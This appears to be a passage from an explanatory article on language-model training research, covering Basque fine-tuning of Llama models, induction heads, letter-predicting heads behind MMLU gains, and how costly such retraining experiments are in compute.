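The effect also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters already predicted Basque well, and leaving out English lowered its exam score by less than a point. Limiting how the weights can change isn't always enough. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, which restricts each update to a simple form, kept most of its score on the pattern test but hardly improved on the exams.

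### The cost of retraining

Switching off a head takes one run of the model, but testing a change to training takes a full training run, and preferably several with different seeds, so most of these experiments use small models. Şahin and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Murfet, who could hasten, delay or prevent induction heads by changing the weight given to particular tokens, in a model with only 3 million parameters.

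The billion-parameter run with suppressed copying used 41.7 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Among the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested without extra practice, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 50 times as many. The largest OLMo run by Huang and colleagues comes within a factor of three of that point, but they used it to study artificial tasks. To test whether the correct letter heads caused the jump on MMLU, researchers would have to suppress those heads throughout a run large enough for the jump to occur, and train a matched control.

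Starting from a finished model, as Elhady and colleagues did, takes much less computation than training one from scratch. But Llama 2 could already learn from examples before they began, so their experiment shows how further training can preserve or destroy that ability, not how it first arose.
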